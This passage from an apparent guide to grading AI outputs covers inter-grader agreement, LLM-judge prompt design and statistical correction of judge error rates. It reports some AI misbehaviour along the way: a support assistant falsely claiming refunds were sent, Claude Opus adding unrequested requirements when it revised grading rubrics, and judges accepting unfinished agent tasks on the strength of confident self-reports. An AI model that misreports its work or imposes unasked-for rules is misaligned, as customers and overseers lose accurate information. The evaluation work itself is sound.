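Kappa depends heavily on how common failures are. If the graders had both passed 44 outputs, both failed 44 and disagreed on the other 12, with each failing six, they would still agree 88% of the time and kappa would be 0.76. If they had both passed 88 and split the other 12 the same way, agreement would still be 88%, but kappa would be −0.06. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes this as the "kappa paradox", where high raw agreement can come with a low kappa when one label dominates.

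Some researchers therefore report an adjusted version. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports an average adjusted kappa of 0.85 for three experts who agreed on 92.6% of labels, most of which were "correct". With two possible labels, the adjusted figure is twice the raw agreement, minus one. The lamp shop's graders would get 0.76, which doesn't show how often they disagreed about failures. Since the shop wants its tests to catch failures, it should look at the four counts in the table as well as any single number.

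*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common industry threshold for strong agreement, but James notes that no set of thresholds is universally accepted. He also recommends reporting a confidence interval. For the lamp shop's 100 outputs, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.75, so the pair's true agreement could be well below 0.60 or well above it.

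Agreement can be far lower when the category is hard to define. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), four people looked for straw-man arguments in the same 151 items. They found 42, 40, 12 and 7, and kappa between any two of them ranged from 0.10 to 0.27.

A high kappa doesn't prove that the graders are right, either. If the shop told them to fail only replies containing the word "refunded", they would agree almost perfectly, but both would miss replies that say "on its way" instead. James adds that experts with similar backgrounds can agree because they share the same blind spots.

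### One expert or several graders

For most small and medium-sized companies, hamel.dev recommends giving one expert, a "benevolent dictator", the final say on what counts as good. Other people can contribute opinions, but having one person decide avoids stalemates. A company that serves several cultures or specialist fields may need more graders, who should label the same outputs separately before discussing them. They should then work out which part of the criteria caused each disagreement and add a rule or example to cover it. If they still disagree, the expert decides and records the reason.

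*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes a larger version of this process. Seven trained annotators labelled a set of model responses separately, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and labelled again. The researchers compared each annotator's labels with those of three experts. A team that copies this method should use new outputs in the second round, because annotators may remember what the workshop decided about the old ones.

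Taking a majority vote without discussion can increase the share of failures that graders miss. In the field experiment behind *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people generally missed a larger share of target images when those images were rarer. In one condition where only 10% of images were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining more people's votes made the miss rate worse. For example, if three graders each independently have a 60% chance of missing a failure, the majority will miss it 65% of the time.

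Relying on a single expert has a different weakness, since nobody else is there to notice when she changes her mind. She can check by mixing some outputs she has already graded into each new batch, with the old verdicts hidden, and counting how many of those verdicts she reverses. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeated items for the same reason.

A second grader is useful even if the lead expert always has the final say. An LLM judge will have only the written criterion and a few examples to go on, so if a colleague can't reproduce the lead expert's verdicts from the same material, the judge may well struggle too. Anthropic's standard that two experts should independently reach the same verdict works well as a test of the criterion's wording, even if only one of them has authority over the criterion.

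### Keeping labels in step with the criteria

Standards may keep changing even after a team has agreed on them, partly because the product improves. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* cites a 2018 study by Levari and colleagues, who found that people widen a category when its members become rare. A reviewer who now rarely sees false refund claims might start failing replies that are merely vague. The field experiment on rare events suggests the opposite risk, that reviewers will miss real failures. A team therefore can't assume that its graders will become either stricter or more lenient as failures become rarer.

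What it can do is date each version of its criteria and store the version number with every label, along with the grader's name and reason. The lamp shop's record might look like this:

| Version | Rule | Reason for the change | Old labels to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2 March) | Fail a reply that claims the shop has issued a refund if the table shows no processed refund | The lamp conversation | None |
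| 2 (9 March) | Treat "on its way" as the same claim | A customer was waiting for money that nobody had sent | Passes that mention a refund |
| 3 (23 March) | Allow "on its way" if the table shows a pending refund | The rule had failed a truthful reply | Fails caused by the version 2 rule |

hamel.dev advises relabelling the affected examples whenever a rule changes. This is usually less work than it sounds, because a stricter rule can only turn passes into fails and a looser one can only turn fails into passes. If the shop has 120 passes and 30 fails when it adopts version 3, it has to reread 30 outputs at most.

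Skipping this step distorts later measurements. If 10 of 100 reference labels still reflect a rule that the team has since reversed, a judge that applies the new rule perfectly will appear only 90% accurate. Keeping the old verdicts instead of overwriting them also helps. If the pass rate falls from 92% to 85% in the week the shop adopts version 2, the team can regrade the previous week's outputs under version 2 and compare the results with the old verdicts to see how much of the fall came from the new rule and how much from the assistant.

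Models can help find the affected examples, but a person should approve changes to the criteria. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), researchers let models revise grading checklists freely. After Claude Opus revised one set over several rounds, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another, mostly because the model had added requirements that reports advise on fixing the problems. The researchers also tried to repair a separate model-written checklist by having the model write its own test reports. The judge gave the verdict the model intended on at least 71 of 72 reports in every round, yet the checklist still passed only 6% of correct reports. The model had written its test reports to the same mistaken standard, so only a comparison with human labels revealed the problem.

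## Writing an LLM judge for one known failure

The lamp shop now has a written rule, a set of dated labels and a query that checks the refunds table in staged tests. It still can't check live conversations, where the query proves little without a second check for whether each reply claims that the shop has sent money. An assistant can word that claim in many ways, so it is reasonable to use an LLM judge to detect it, at least until the shop has seen enough wordings to try doing so in code.

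The engineer should first check the assistant's prompt. If it doesn't tell the assistant to wait for the refund tool's confirmation, adding that instruction may remove most of the failures. hamel.dev advises saving judges for failures that survive such fixes, because each judge needs labels and weekly maintenance. The shop may still want a judge in case the failure comes back, because a false refund claim is serious.

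*Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) contains instructions for coding agents on building evaluations. The instructions for judges, which Kortix also hosts, divide a judge prompt into four parts: the question, definitions of pass and fail, labelled examples, and a fixed output format.

### One question and the evidence for it

The judge's question should cover a single failure. If a judge fails a conversation for "bad support", the engineer still has to work out what went wrong. According to hamel.dev, the most common mistake is making one judge look for too many kinds of error. Anthropic also recommends a separate judge for each quality.

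Broader questions can work when the output is simple. Husain's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* describes a judge for the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, which decided whether an assistant had turned plain-English requests into good database queries. After three rounds of revision, the judge agreed with the company's expert, Phillip Carter, more than 90% of the time, on a set where about half the queries were bad. But Carter saw the judge's critiques and verdicts before writing his own, and said they made him realise he had been inconsistent on some edge cases. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from Carter's judgements shifting towards the judge's, as the crowdworkers' judgements shifted towards GPT-4's in Schroeder and colleagues' study.

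The judge also needs the right evidence and little else. hamel.dev warns that extra context can make a judge worse, and suggests removing one piece at a time and checking whether the verdicts still match the human labels. For very long traces, the judge can use a search tool, but that adds cost and delay.

For the refund failure, the judge needs the assistant's messages, the customer's messages, and the order's rows from the refunds table. Without the customer's messages, the judge couldn't tell that a reply like "Yes, that's done" was answering "did you refund me?" The judge doesn't need the returns policy or the product lookups. The rows should show the table as it was when the assistant replied. Otherwise, a refund that staff issued the next morning would make a false claim look true.

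Using the table also fixes the judge's earlier question, which had it check only for refund calls in the trace. Advani found that judges trust a confident closing message. The table may help with this because it puts the contradicting evidence next to the claim, but the shop will have to measure whether it does.

### A sample prompt

```text
Decide only whether a support assistant told a customer that the shop had
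sent a refund, or was sending one, when the records don't support that claim.
```

FAIL if the assistant says or clearly implies that
- the customer has been refunded, but no matching row is "processed"; or
- a refund is on its way, but no matching row is "pending" or "processed".

PASS otherwise, including offers, refusals and truthful error messages.

UNKNOWN if the messages or records are missing or unreadable.

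Ignore tone and whether the customer deserved a refund.

Example 1
Reply: "I've refunded $48 to your card."   Records: no rows
Reasons: The reply states that the refund is complete. No row supports it.
Verdict: FAIL

Example 2
Reply: "Your $48 is on its way."   Records: $48.00, pending
Reasons: The reply says that money is coming, and a pending row for the
same amount supports that. It doesn't say that the refund is complete.
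Verdict: PASS

Example 3 (borderline)
Reply: "You'll see the $48 within five days."   Records: no rows
Reasons: The reply never says "refund", but a customer would conclude
that the shop has sent the money. No row supports that.
Verdict: FAIL

Messages: {messages}
Refund records at the time of the reply: {refund_rows}
Return JSON with two fields in this order: "reasons", "verdict".
```

The definitions follow version 3 of the shop's rule, which allows "on its way" when a refund is pending. The third example, the borderline case, matters most. The instructions on Kortix call for at least one clear pass, one clear fail and one borderline case, and describe borderline cases as the most valuable. They say that two to four examples are typical and that performance stops improving after four to eight. The reasons in the examples need to be specific because the judge will copy their level of detail.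 Husain's guide suggests writing the reasons so that a new employee could understand them.

Borderline cases also expose gaps in the rule. "I'll get that refund started for you" could be a promise to start the refund or a claim that the process has begun. The support lead has to decide how to treat it, and the prompt should include her decision if such replies are common.

Anthropic recommends the "unknown" option so that a judge without enough information doesn't invent an answer. The Kortix instructions allow only pass and fail. The two approaches are compatible if the harness sends every "unknown" to a person and never counts it as a pass. The shop should count the "unknown" verdicts, because a judge that answers "unknown" to every difficult reply will look accurate on the rest. If the database lookup fails, the harness can detect that and skip the judge.

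The output format puts the reasons before the verdict because each token an LLM writes depends on those before it. If the verdict comes first, the explanation can only justify it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges that were told to give verdicts with no explanation. This generally made them less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed about the same or improved slightly.

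The benefit may therefore be smaller for the best current models, many of which reason before they begin their answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten such models in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* and found that reducing reasoning effort from medium to low had no meaningful effect on accuracy, though models still do some reasoning before the verdict at low effort. Even if written reasons don't improve accuracy, they help the engineer see why a judge went wrong.

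### Splitting the labelled examples

An engineer who writes a prompt while looking at 150 labelled replies can't use the same replies to find out how well it works. hamel.dev recommends dividing the labels into three sets. With 200 labels, the division might look like this:

| Set | Recommended share | Labels | What the engineer does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt examples | 10–20% | 30 | Picks a few to put in the prompt |
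| Development set | 40–45% | 85 | Runs the judge, reads the disagreements, revises the prompt |
| Test set | 40–45% | 85 | Runs the finished judge once |

hamel.dev would like the development and test sets to contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails each. That makes at least 60 examples per set, so the lower end of its advice, 100 labels per failure, isn't enough. The shop would need about 135 to 150, roughly half of them failures.

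Finding the failures is the hard part. If 1% of conversations contain a false refund claim, the shop would have to read about 10,000 random traces to collect 100 of them. Targeted searches and staged failures are quicker, but both have drawbacks. A search for the word "refund" will miss "You'll see the $48 within five days", so a judge tested only on the search results won't be tested on that wording. Staged cases that differ by only a few words should all go into the same set, or the test set will contain near-copies of examples used to develop the prompt. A set split evenly between failures and passes also has a different failure rate from live traffic, so the shop has to correct for this when it estimates how often the failure occurs.

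The engineer then runs the judge on the development set and reads each case where its verdict differs from the label. The cause may be a vague prompt, a wrong label, or evidence the judge lacks. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, a version of Husain and Shankar's instructions for testing judges, suggests revising until the judge rejects more than 90% of the bad outputs in the development set and accepts more than 90% of the good ones. The engineer uses the test set only after that.

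Every revision makes the development score a little less trustworthy, even if the prompt contains none of the development examples, because the engineer keeps whichever changes work best on those 85 replies. Suppose twenty versions of the prompt would each agree with the expert on 85% of all replies, and their mistakes were unrelated. The best of them would typically score about 92% on the development set by luck alone. Choosing versions this way always inflates the score, though usually by less than in this example, because real versions of a prompt share many of their mistakes.

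A much lower score on the test set suggests that the prompt fits the development examples too closely, though a gap of five points could easily be chance with sets of this size. If the engineer revises the prompt in response, she needs newly labeled examples for the next final test, since the old test set has influenced the judge.

### Six rounds on 54 code directories

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) contains a rare round-by-round record of an attempt to improve a judge. Wahi, an AI research engineer, spent months running systems in which one model rewrote another's prompt to raise its score. His field report covers ten evaluation suites of 9 to 100 cases and lists eleven ways the scores misled him. Nine of the suites were for reviewing contracts and other legal documents. The tenth was for judging code quality, and it was the only one where the judge's outputs and the reference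 labels were both numerical scores.

In that suite, a judge rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5. Wahi measured how often the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores and how far apart they were on average.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (starting rubric) | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to make it less lenient | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
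| 3 | A cap on scores for code with a type of memory leak | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | A cap for interface code that leaves subscriptions open | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the rubric produced no lasting improvement. The sixth round changed only the order of the output, so that the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Wahi argues that a judge can ignore a rubric but can't give its score first if the output format prevents it.

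That explanation fits the way LLMs produce text, but the evidence for it is thin. Round 6 beat round 5, the worst round, by five directories and the starting rubric by three. Even if five directories improved and none got worse, chance would produce a change that one-sided, in either direction, about one time in sixteen. Wahi ran each version once, although he reports that rerunning an unchanged suite usually changed the result by one case at most. All his models came from one company's product family. The fall in average error makes a real improvement more likely, and the remedy takes almost no effort, so the shop has little reason to wait for better evidence.

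The reference labels are a bigger problem. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories. Wahi then tuned a model until its scores came within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. The sixth round may therefore have made the judge more like that model, and not necessarily more like the engineers. Wahi acknowledges this and says the alternative was no benchmark.

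The labels also make his most striking comparison harder to interpret. A prompt that he had tuned on 15 directories reached 80% agreement with human labels there, but only 51.9% agreement on all 54. If the 15 were part of the 54 and the judge did equally well on them both times, it matched just 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, which probably explains much of it, but a model made most of the labels in the larger set, so the two scores partly measure agreement with different kinds of labels. The 80% is also imprecise, since 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%.

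Rubric edits may still be useful, even though he failed to improve his rubric. A score cap for memory leaks can only change the scores of directories that contain a leak, and "code quality" on a five-point scale is much harder to define than a false refund claim. Honeycomb's judge made a simpler decision and improved within three rounds, with an expert's critiques in its prompt.

### More detail and a different model

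Editing a judge's prompt can change the kind of mistakes it makes with little effect on its accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort judge whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions matched the known correct answers. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, and longer prompts barely changed that. But false passes made up 81% of the mistakes with the shortest prompts and 52% with the longest. An engineer who adds detail to a prompt to catch more false refund claims should therefore check that the judge hasn't started rejecting truthful replies.

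Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts, cheaper models and low reasoning effort, but this advice may not suit the lamp shop. A capable model doesn't need instructions on what it means for an answer to match a key, but it does need the shop's rule that "on its way" is allowed only when a refund is pending. The accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers took the judges' own verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the combinations agreed.

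The choice of model made more difference than the prompt. On questions where nearly all the judges agreed, the remaining mistakes of three OpenAI models were all false fails, while those of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash were all false passes. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been biased towards output from its own model family. According to hamel.dev, using the same model for the product and the judge is usually fine if the verdicts match human labels. The site suggests starting with a strong model and testing whether a cheaper one does nearly as well. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest combining two or three models, which multiplies the cost.

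### Pass/fail, scales and partial credit

hamel.dev argues firmly for pass or fail over ratings from 1 to 5. People disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, often choose the middle to avoid a decision, and need larger samples to detect a change. Husain's guide adds that nobody knows what to do about a 3. If severity matters, the Kortix instructions recommend two pass/fail judges, such as one for "factually wrong" and one for "dangerously wrong".

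Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and a single pass/fail verdict hides that difference. hamel.dev would record the same progress as separate pass/fail checks. They differ mainly in how they combine the checks. hamel.dev prefers to measure the share of examples that pass every check, while Anthropic also accepts a weighted score with a threshold.

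Whether to give partial credit depends on what the score is for. While the shop is building its assistant, partial credit shows whether the assistant is getting closer to handling a whole refund. Partial credit could be dangerous in a release test, because an assistant that finds the order, verifies the customer, stays polite and lies about the refund would score 75%.

Research on rating scales doesn't settle the argument. The Kortix instructions go too far in saying that scores from 1 to 5 "can't be calibrated". When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate how positive or negative sentences were on a seven-point scale, the ratings differed from the human average by only 0.37 points on average. Toxicity ratings were further off, and people also agreed less about those. But each human average combined ratings from ten or more people, whereas the lamp shop has one support lead.

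No scale is clearly best, either. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found slightly smaller errors with scales of 0–1 and 0–100 than with two seven-point scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compared models with 12 graduate students on 150 items, found closer agreement on a scale of 0–5 than on 0–10 or 0–100. Neither study had judges grade the same items both on a scale and as pass or fail, the comparison needed to test hamel.dev's advice.

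For qualities that come in degrees, a judge can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. The practitioners in Ashktorab and colleagues' study preferred this for subjective or nuanced criteria, and preferred grading outputs singly when they wanted clarity and control. A comparison could help the shop choose between two styles of apology. Pass or fail is a better fit for checking whether a particular refund claim was true, since two compared replies might both be false.

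### Tuning the prompt automatically

A prompt tuner such as GEPA can also revise the judge's prompt. It tries changes, runs each version on the development set and uses the judge's agreement with human labels to decide what to try next. Husain's older guide reports little success with such tools. hamel.dev now recommends them, but only after a person has read some of the cases where the judge and the human labels disagree.

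Prompt tuning is unlikely to be too expensive. Trying 50 prompts on 85 examples takes 4,250 calls, which would cost less than $7 at the price Li paid for a strong judge on short inputs. Longer prompts would cost a few times more. The tuner depends completely on the examples' labels.

A prompt tuner needs one clearly defined failure, because "find all errors" is too vague to measure. The judge's prompt must also contain the right evidence. For example, if an engineer leaves out refund rows, no rewording will let the judge detect that a claim depending on them is false. Wrong labels are worse, because the tuner will change the prompt to match them. In one of Wahi's contract suites, a tuner deleted correct tax rules from an agent's prompt to match a label that a software error had reversed.

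A tuner can try far more versions of the prompt than a person would, so it can overfit the development set in an afternoon. The engineer must never give it the test set, and should still read the winning prompt before using it. If all the shop's bad examples came from staged lamp conversations, the tuner might add a rule that fails any reply mentioning $48. That rule would also score well on a test set from the same conversations, so the labeled examples need to include other products and amounts.

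## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

Once the engineer has finished revising the prompt, she runs the judge on the 85 replies in the test set and compares its verdicts with the support lead's. Suppose she gets these counts:

| | Lead passes | Lead fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 38 | 18 |
| **Judge fails** | 2 | 27 |
| **Total** | 40 | 45 |

The judge made 18 false passes and two false fails. Its *good-pass rate*, *s*, is the share of good replies it accepted (38 of 40, or 0.95). Its *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of bad replies it rejected (27 of 45, or 0.60). Papers call these rates sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the good-pass rate if the paper counts good outputs as "positive", and the catch rate if it counts bad outputs as "positive".

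The catch rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 45 bad replies. The true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 73%, well below the 90% that skills.sh suggests. Many judges in published tests have done worse.

### Why overall agreement misleads

The judge agreed with the support lead on 65 of the 85 replies, or 76%. That percentage depends on how many of the replies were bad, so it would change on live traffic even if the judge behaved the same way.

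| Share of replies that are bad | Agreement of this judge | Agreement of a judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (the test set) | 76% | 47% |
| 10% | 92% | 90% |
| 1% | 95% | 99% |

When only 1% of replies are bad, a judge that never rejects anything beats the shop's judge on overall agreement, although it's useless.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real choice between two judges at Meta. Of 1,000 labelled outputs, 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of them and wrongly rejected 133 good outputs, while judge B caught 47 and wrongly rejected 69. Judge B agreed with the labels on 90% of outputs and judge A on 85%, but approving every output would have matched 92% of the labels.

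Collot and colleagues recommend comparing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of *s* and *c*, which doesn't depend on how common failures are. Judge A scores higher on this measure, 0.81 to 0.75. In 100,000 simulated cases, choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the one that was best at ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% when choosing by overall agreement. The simulation drew the judges' error rates at random from the full range of 0 to 1, which means many of the simulated judges were worse than any a team would consider using.

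Balanced accuracy suits a team that wants to compare versions of a product, but it may not suit one whose staff read every rejected output. They would have to read 196 outputs to find 63 bad ones with judge A, and 116 to find 47 with judge B. Balanced accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. For the lamp shop, a false fail wastes a minute of a reviewer's time, while a false pass can leave a customer without her money, so the shop should look at *s* and *c* separately.

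### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose 200 of the shop's 2,000 daily conversations are about refunds, and 90% of those are good. Then a change to the assistant cuts the share of good ones to 70%. If the judge has the rates measured above, its verdicts will look like this:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Good conversations | 180 | 140 |
| Good ones that the judge accepts (95%) | 171 | 133 |
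| Bad conversations | 20 | 60 |
| Bad ones that the judge accepts (40%) | 8 | 24 |
| Pass rate the shop sees | 179 of 200 (89.5%) | 157 of 200 (78.5%) |

Before the change, the judge's pass rate was almost exactly right, but only because its eight false passes and nine false fails nearly cancelled out. After the change, the errors no longer cancelled out, and the judge's pass rate fell by 11 points when the true pass rate fell by 20.

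The table's arithmetic works for any pass rate. If θ is the true share of good outputs, the judge accepts a share *s* of those and a share 1 − *c* of the rest, so the pass rate it reports is

*p* = θ*s* + (1 − θ)(1 − *c*)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives *p* = (1 − *c*) + θ(*s* + *c* − 1). The judge therefore shrinks every real change by the factor *s* + *c* − 1, known as Youden's J. Here it is 0.55. For a judge that guesses, it is zero, and the reported pass rate stays the same however good or bad the assistant becomes. Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

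θ = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

After the change, the corrected share is (0.785 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.70, which matches the true share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for LLM judges.

The formula can give impossible answers. With the shop's rates, it puts θ above 100% whenever the judge passes more than 95% of conversations, and below zero whenever it passes fewer than 40%. Lee and colleagues replace such results with 100% or zero. Small samples can produce them by chance, but repeated ones suggest that the measured rates don't apply to the conversations being judged.

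The correction also adjusts only the total, so the shop learns that about 24 false refund claims got through that day but not which customers received them.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

A corrected pass rate is uncertain because the shop has judged only some conversations and because it has estimated *s* and *c* from a small labelled set. If it has judged *n* conversations and labelled *b* bad replies and *g* good ones, the variance of the estimate is roughly

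[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*b* + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*g*] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Suppose the shop has judged 1,000 refund conversations since the change. The three terms in the square brackets are then about 0.00017, 0.00048 and 0.00058. Dividing their sum by 0.55² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 6.4 points, so the 95% interval is 70% ± 12.5 points. Lee and colleagues add a small-sample adjustment, which gives an interval from 58% to 86%.

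A shop that ignored the judge's errors would report 78.5% ± 2.5 points, which looks far more precise but doesn't contain the true figure. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true pass rate, except at a few pass rates where the judge's errors canceled out. Corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

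Most of the uncertainty in the shop's estimate comes from the labels. Judging an unlimited number of conversations would narrow the interval only from ± 12.5 points to ± 11.6, so a team that wants a better estimate needs more labels or a better judge.

Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a labelling budget between good and bad outputs. They suggest labelling about ten of each to get rough values for *s* and *c*, and then aiming for

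*b* / *g* ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *c*) / (1 − *s*)]

With the shop's rates from before the change, this comes to about one bad reply for every three good ones, even though the judge is much worse at recognising bad replies. When nine conversations in ten are good, a small error in *s* affects the total more than a larger error in *c*. The rule assumes that both rates are close to 1. The full variance formula doesn't assume this, and it gives one bad reply for every four good ones.

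That split gives the most precise pass rate, but it would give the shop only 17 bad replies out of 85, too few to estimate the catch rate well. hamel.dev's advice to include 30 to 50 each of good and bad replies is better for checking whether the judge catches failures at all.

The support lead could estimate the pass rate more simply by labelling 85 randomly chosen refund conversations and reporting the share that are good. After the change, her interval would be ± 9.7 points, narrower than the judge's. Lee and colleagues calculate when a judge is worth using for this purpose. Assuming that *s* and *c* are equal, that the judge can examine unlimited outputs, and that the labelled set is a large random sample, both rates must exceed about 85% when half the outputs are good. By the same formula, they must exceed about 93% when 90% of the outputs are good, and 99% when 99% are.

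Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the older GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. A judge that falls short can still pick out individual conversations for people to read. The shop can also reuse its labels every week if the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas without a judge the support lead would have to label a new sample each time.

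### When the labels come from another model

Suppose the shop is considering a new model for its assistant. The current model gives good replies in 75% of refund conversations and the new one in 70%. The new model's false claims are subtler, so the judge catches 40% of them instead of 60%.

The judge passes 81.25% of the current assistant's conversations, which the correction correctly adjusts to 75%. It passes 84.5% of the new assistant's conversations. If the shop corrects that score with the old rates, it gets 81% and wrongly concludes that the new model is better. The judge's lower catch rate added six points to the new assistant's raw score, and dividing by 0.55 increased the error to 11 points.

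Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case when Mistral Large judged the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The judge was poor for both models but much worse for Gemma, where *s* + *c* − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
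|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same judge error rates for both models made a wrong answer much worse. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was then too wide to be useful. The results were similar with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B.

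PPI++ was the only method that clearly picked the right model, but it overestimated Gemma's lead so much that its interval missed the true value. The method starts from the pass rate in a human-labelled sample, then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all outputs and its pass rate on the sample. If the judge is poor, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels.

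PPI++ also needs a fresh labelled sample from each system, drawn at random so that its mix of good and bad outputs matches the full set. Lee and colleagues show that PPI++ becomes biased when the mix differs. Their own correction stays unbiased as long as *s* and *c* stay the same, so it suits a labelled set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs.

Fiedler recommends measuring *s* and *c* separately for each model before comparing scores, but this check can miss a problem. On maths questions, he found no clear difference between the judge's error rates for the two models, whose true accuracies were almost identical. Yet using the same rates for both still put Gemma nine points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler's judges were weak, and a better judge would magnify such errors less, but a narrow lead based on shared rates is still suspect.

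The judge's error rates can also differ between kinds of output from a single model, such as staged and live conversations. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that lets these rates vary between groups of outputs. The shop would still need labels from each group.

### How lenient judges are

Several studies have found that judges accept bad outputs more readily than they reject good ones. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, called this "agreeableness bias". They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils, then had the same models judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of those comments invalid.

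Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with those rates would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted every comment. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). The 14 judges unanimously accepted more than a quarter of the invalid comments.

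Those models are now old. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges, including several from 2026, on 1,019 recorded runs of agents operating computers and phones. Three people labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled their disagreements. A harder subset of 284 runs came mostly from those on which the labellers had disagreed.

| Judge | Good-pass rate, all runs | Catch rate, all runs | Good-pass rate, hard runs | Catch rate, hard runs |
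|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 69% | 91% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 87% | 48% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 89% | 70% | 70% |

Newer and larger models did better, and the best were about equally good at recognising successes and failures. Across all the judges, however, false passes outnumbered false fails by three to one. The most common mistake by far was accepting an unfinished task. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's account of its thoughts and actions, 23% of verdicts changed, compared with 5–7% when they changed which screenshots the judge saw. The judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, which fits Advani's finding that judges trust a confident closing message.

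Not all judges are lenient, though. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Claude and Gemini judges made more than three false fails for every false pass when grading legal research. GPT-5.4 made 1.3, which the researchers call mildly strict. But experts passed about 68% of the items, so the judges had about twice as many chances to make a false fail as a false pass. After adjusting for that, GPT-5.4 was more likely to pass a bad item than fail a good one, while the Claude and Gemini judges were still strict.

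In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the mistakes by the three best small judges were false passes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also measure leniency as a share of mistakes. To calculate a catch rate from either figure, the reader also needs to know how many outputs were bad and how many mistakes the judge made.

Wahi's field report gives three examples of the judge's leniency. One program kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash it under heavy use. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while the expert gave it 1. Another program left event subscriptions open after closing the part of the interface that used them. The judge gave it 4 overall and the expert gave it 2. A third contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge also gave it 4 and praised the error handling as "defensive".

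In the third program, the judge counted the code that discarded errors as a strength, so telling it to look more carefully probably wouldn't have helped. Because Wahi picked these cases as illustrations, they don't show how often such mistakes happen. He also describes a judge that was strict about the wrong thing, failing an agent because it flagged an illegal three-year contract term instead of a stray semicolon.

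### What reduces the errors

Adding more judges, a popular remedy, helps less than people might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A majority vote of the nine would have been right about 94% of the time if their mistakes had been unrelated, but it was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the vote.

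The models tended to fail on the same items. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

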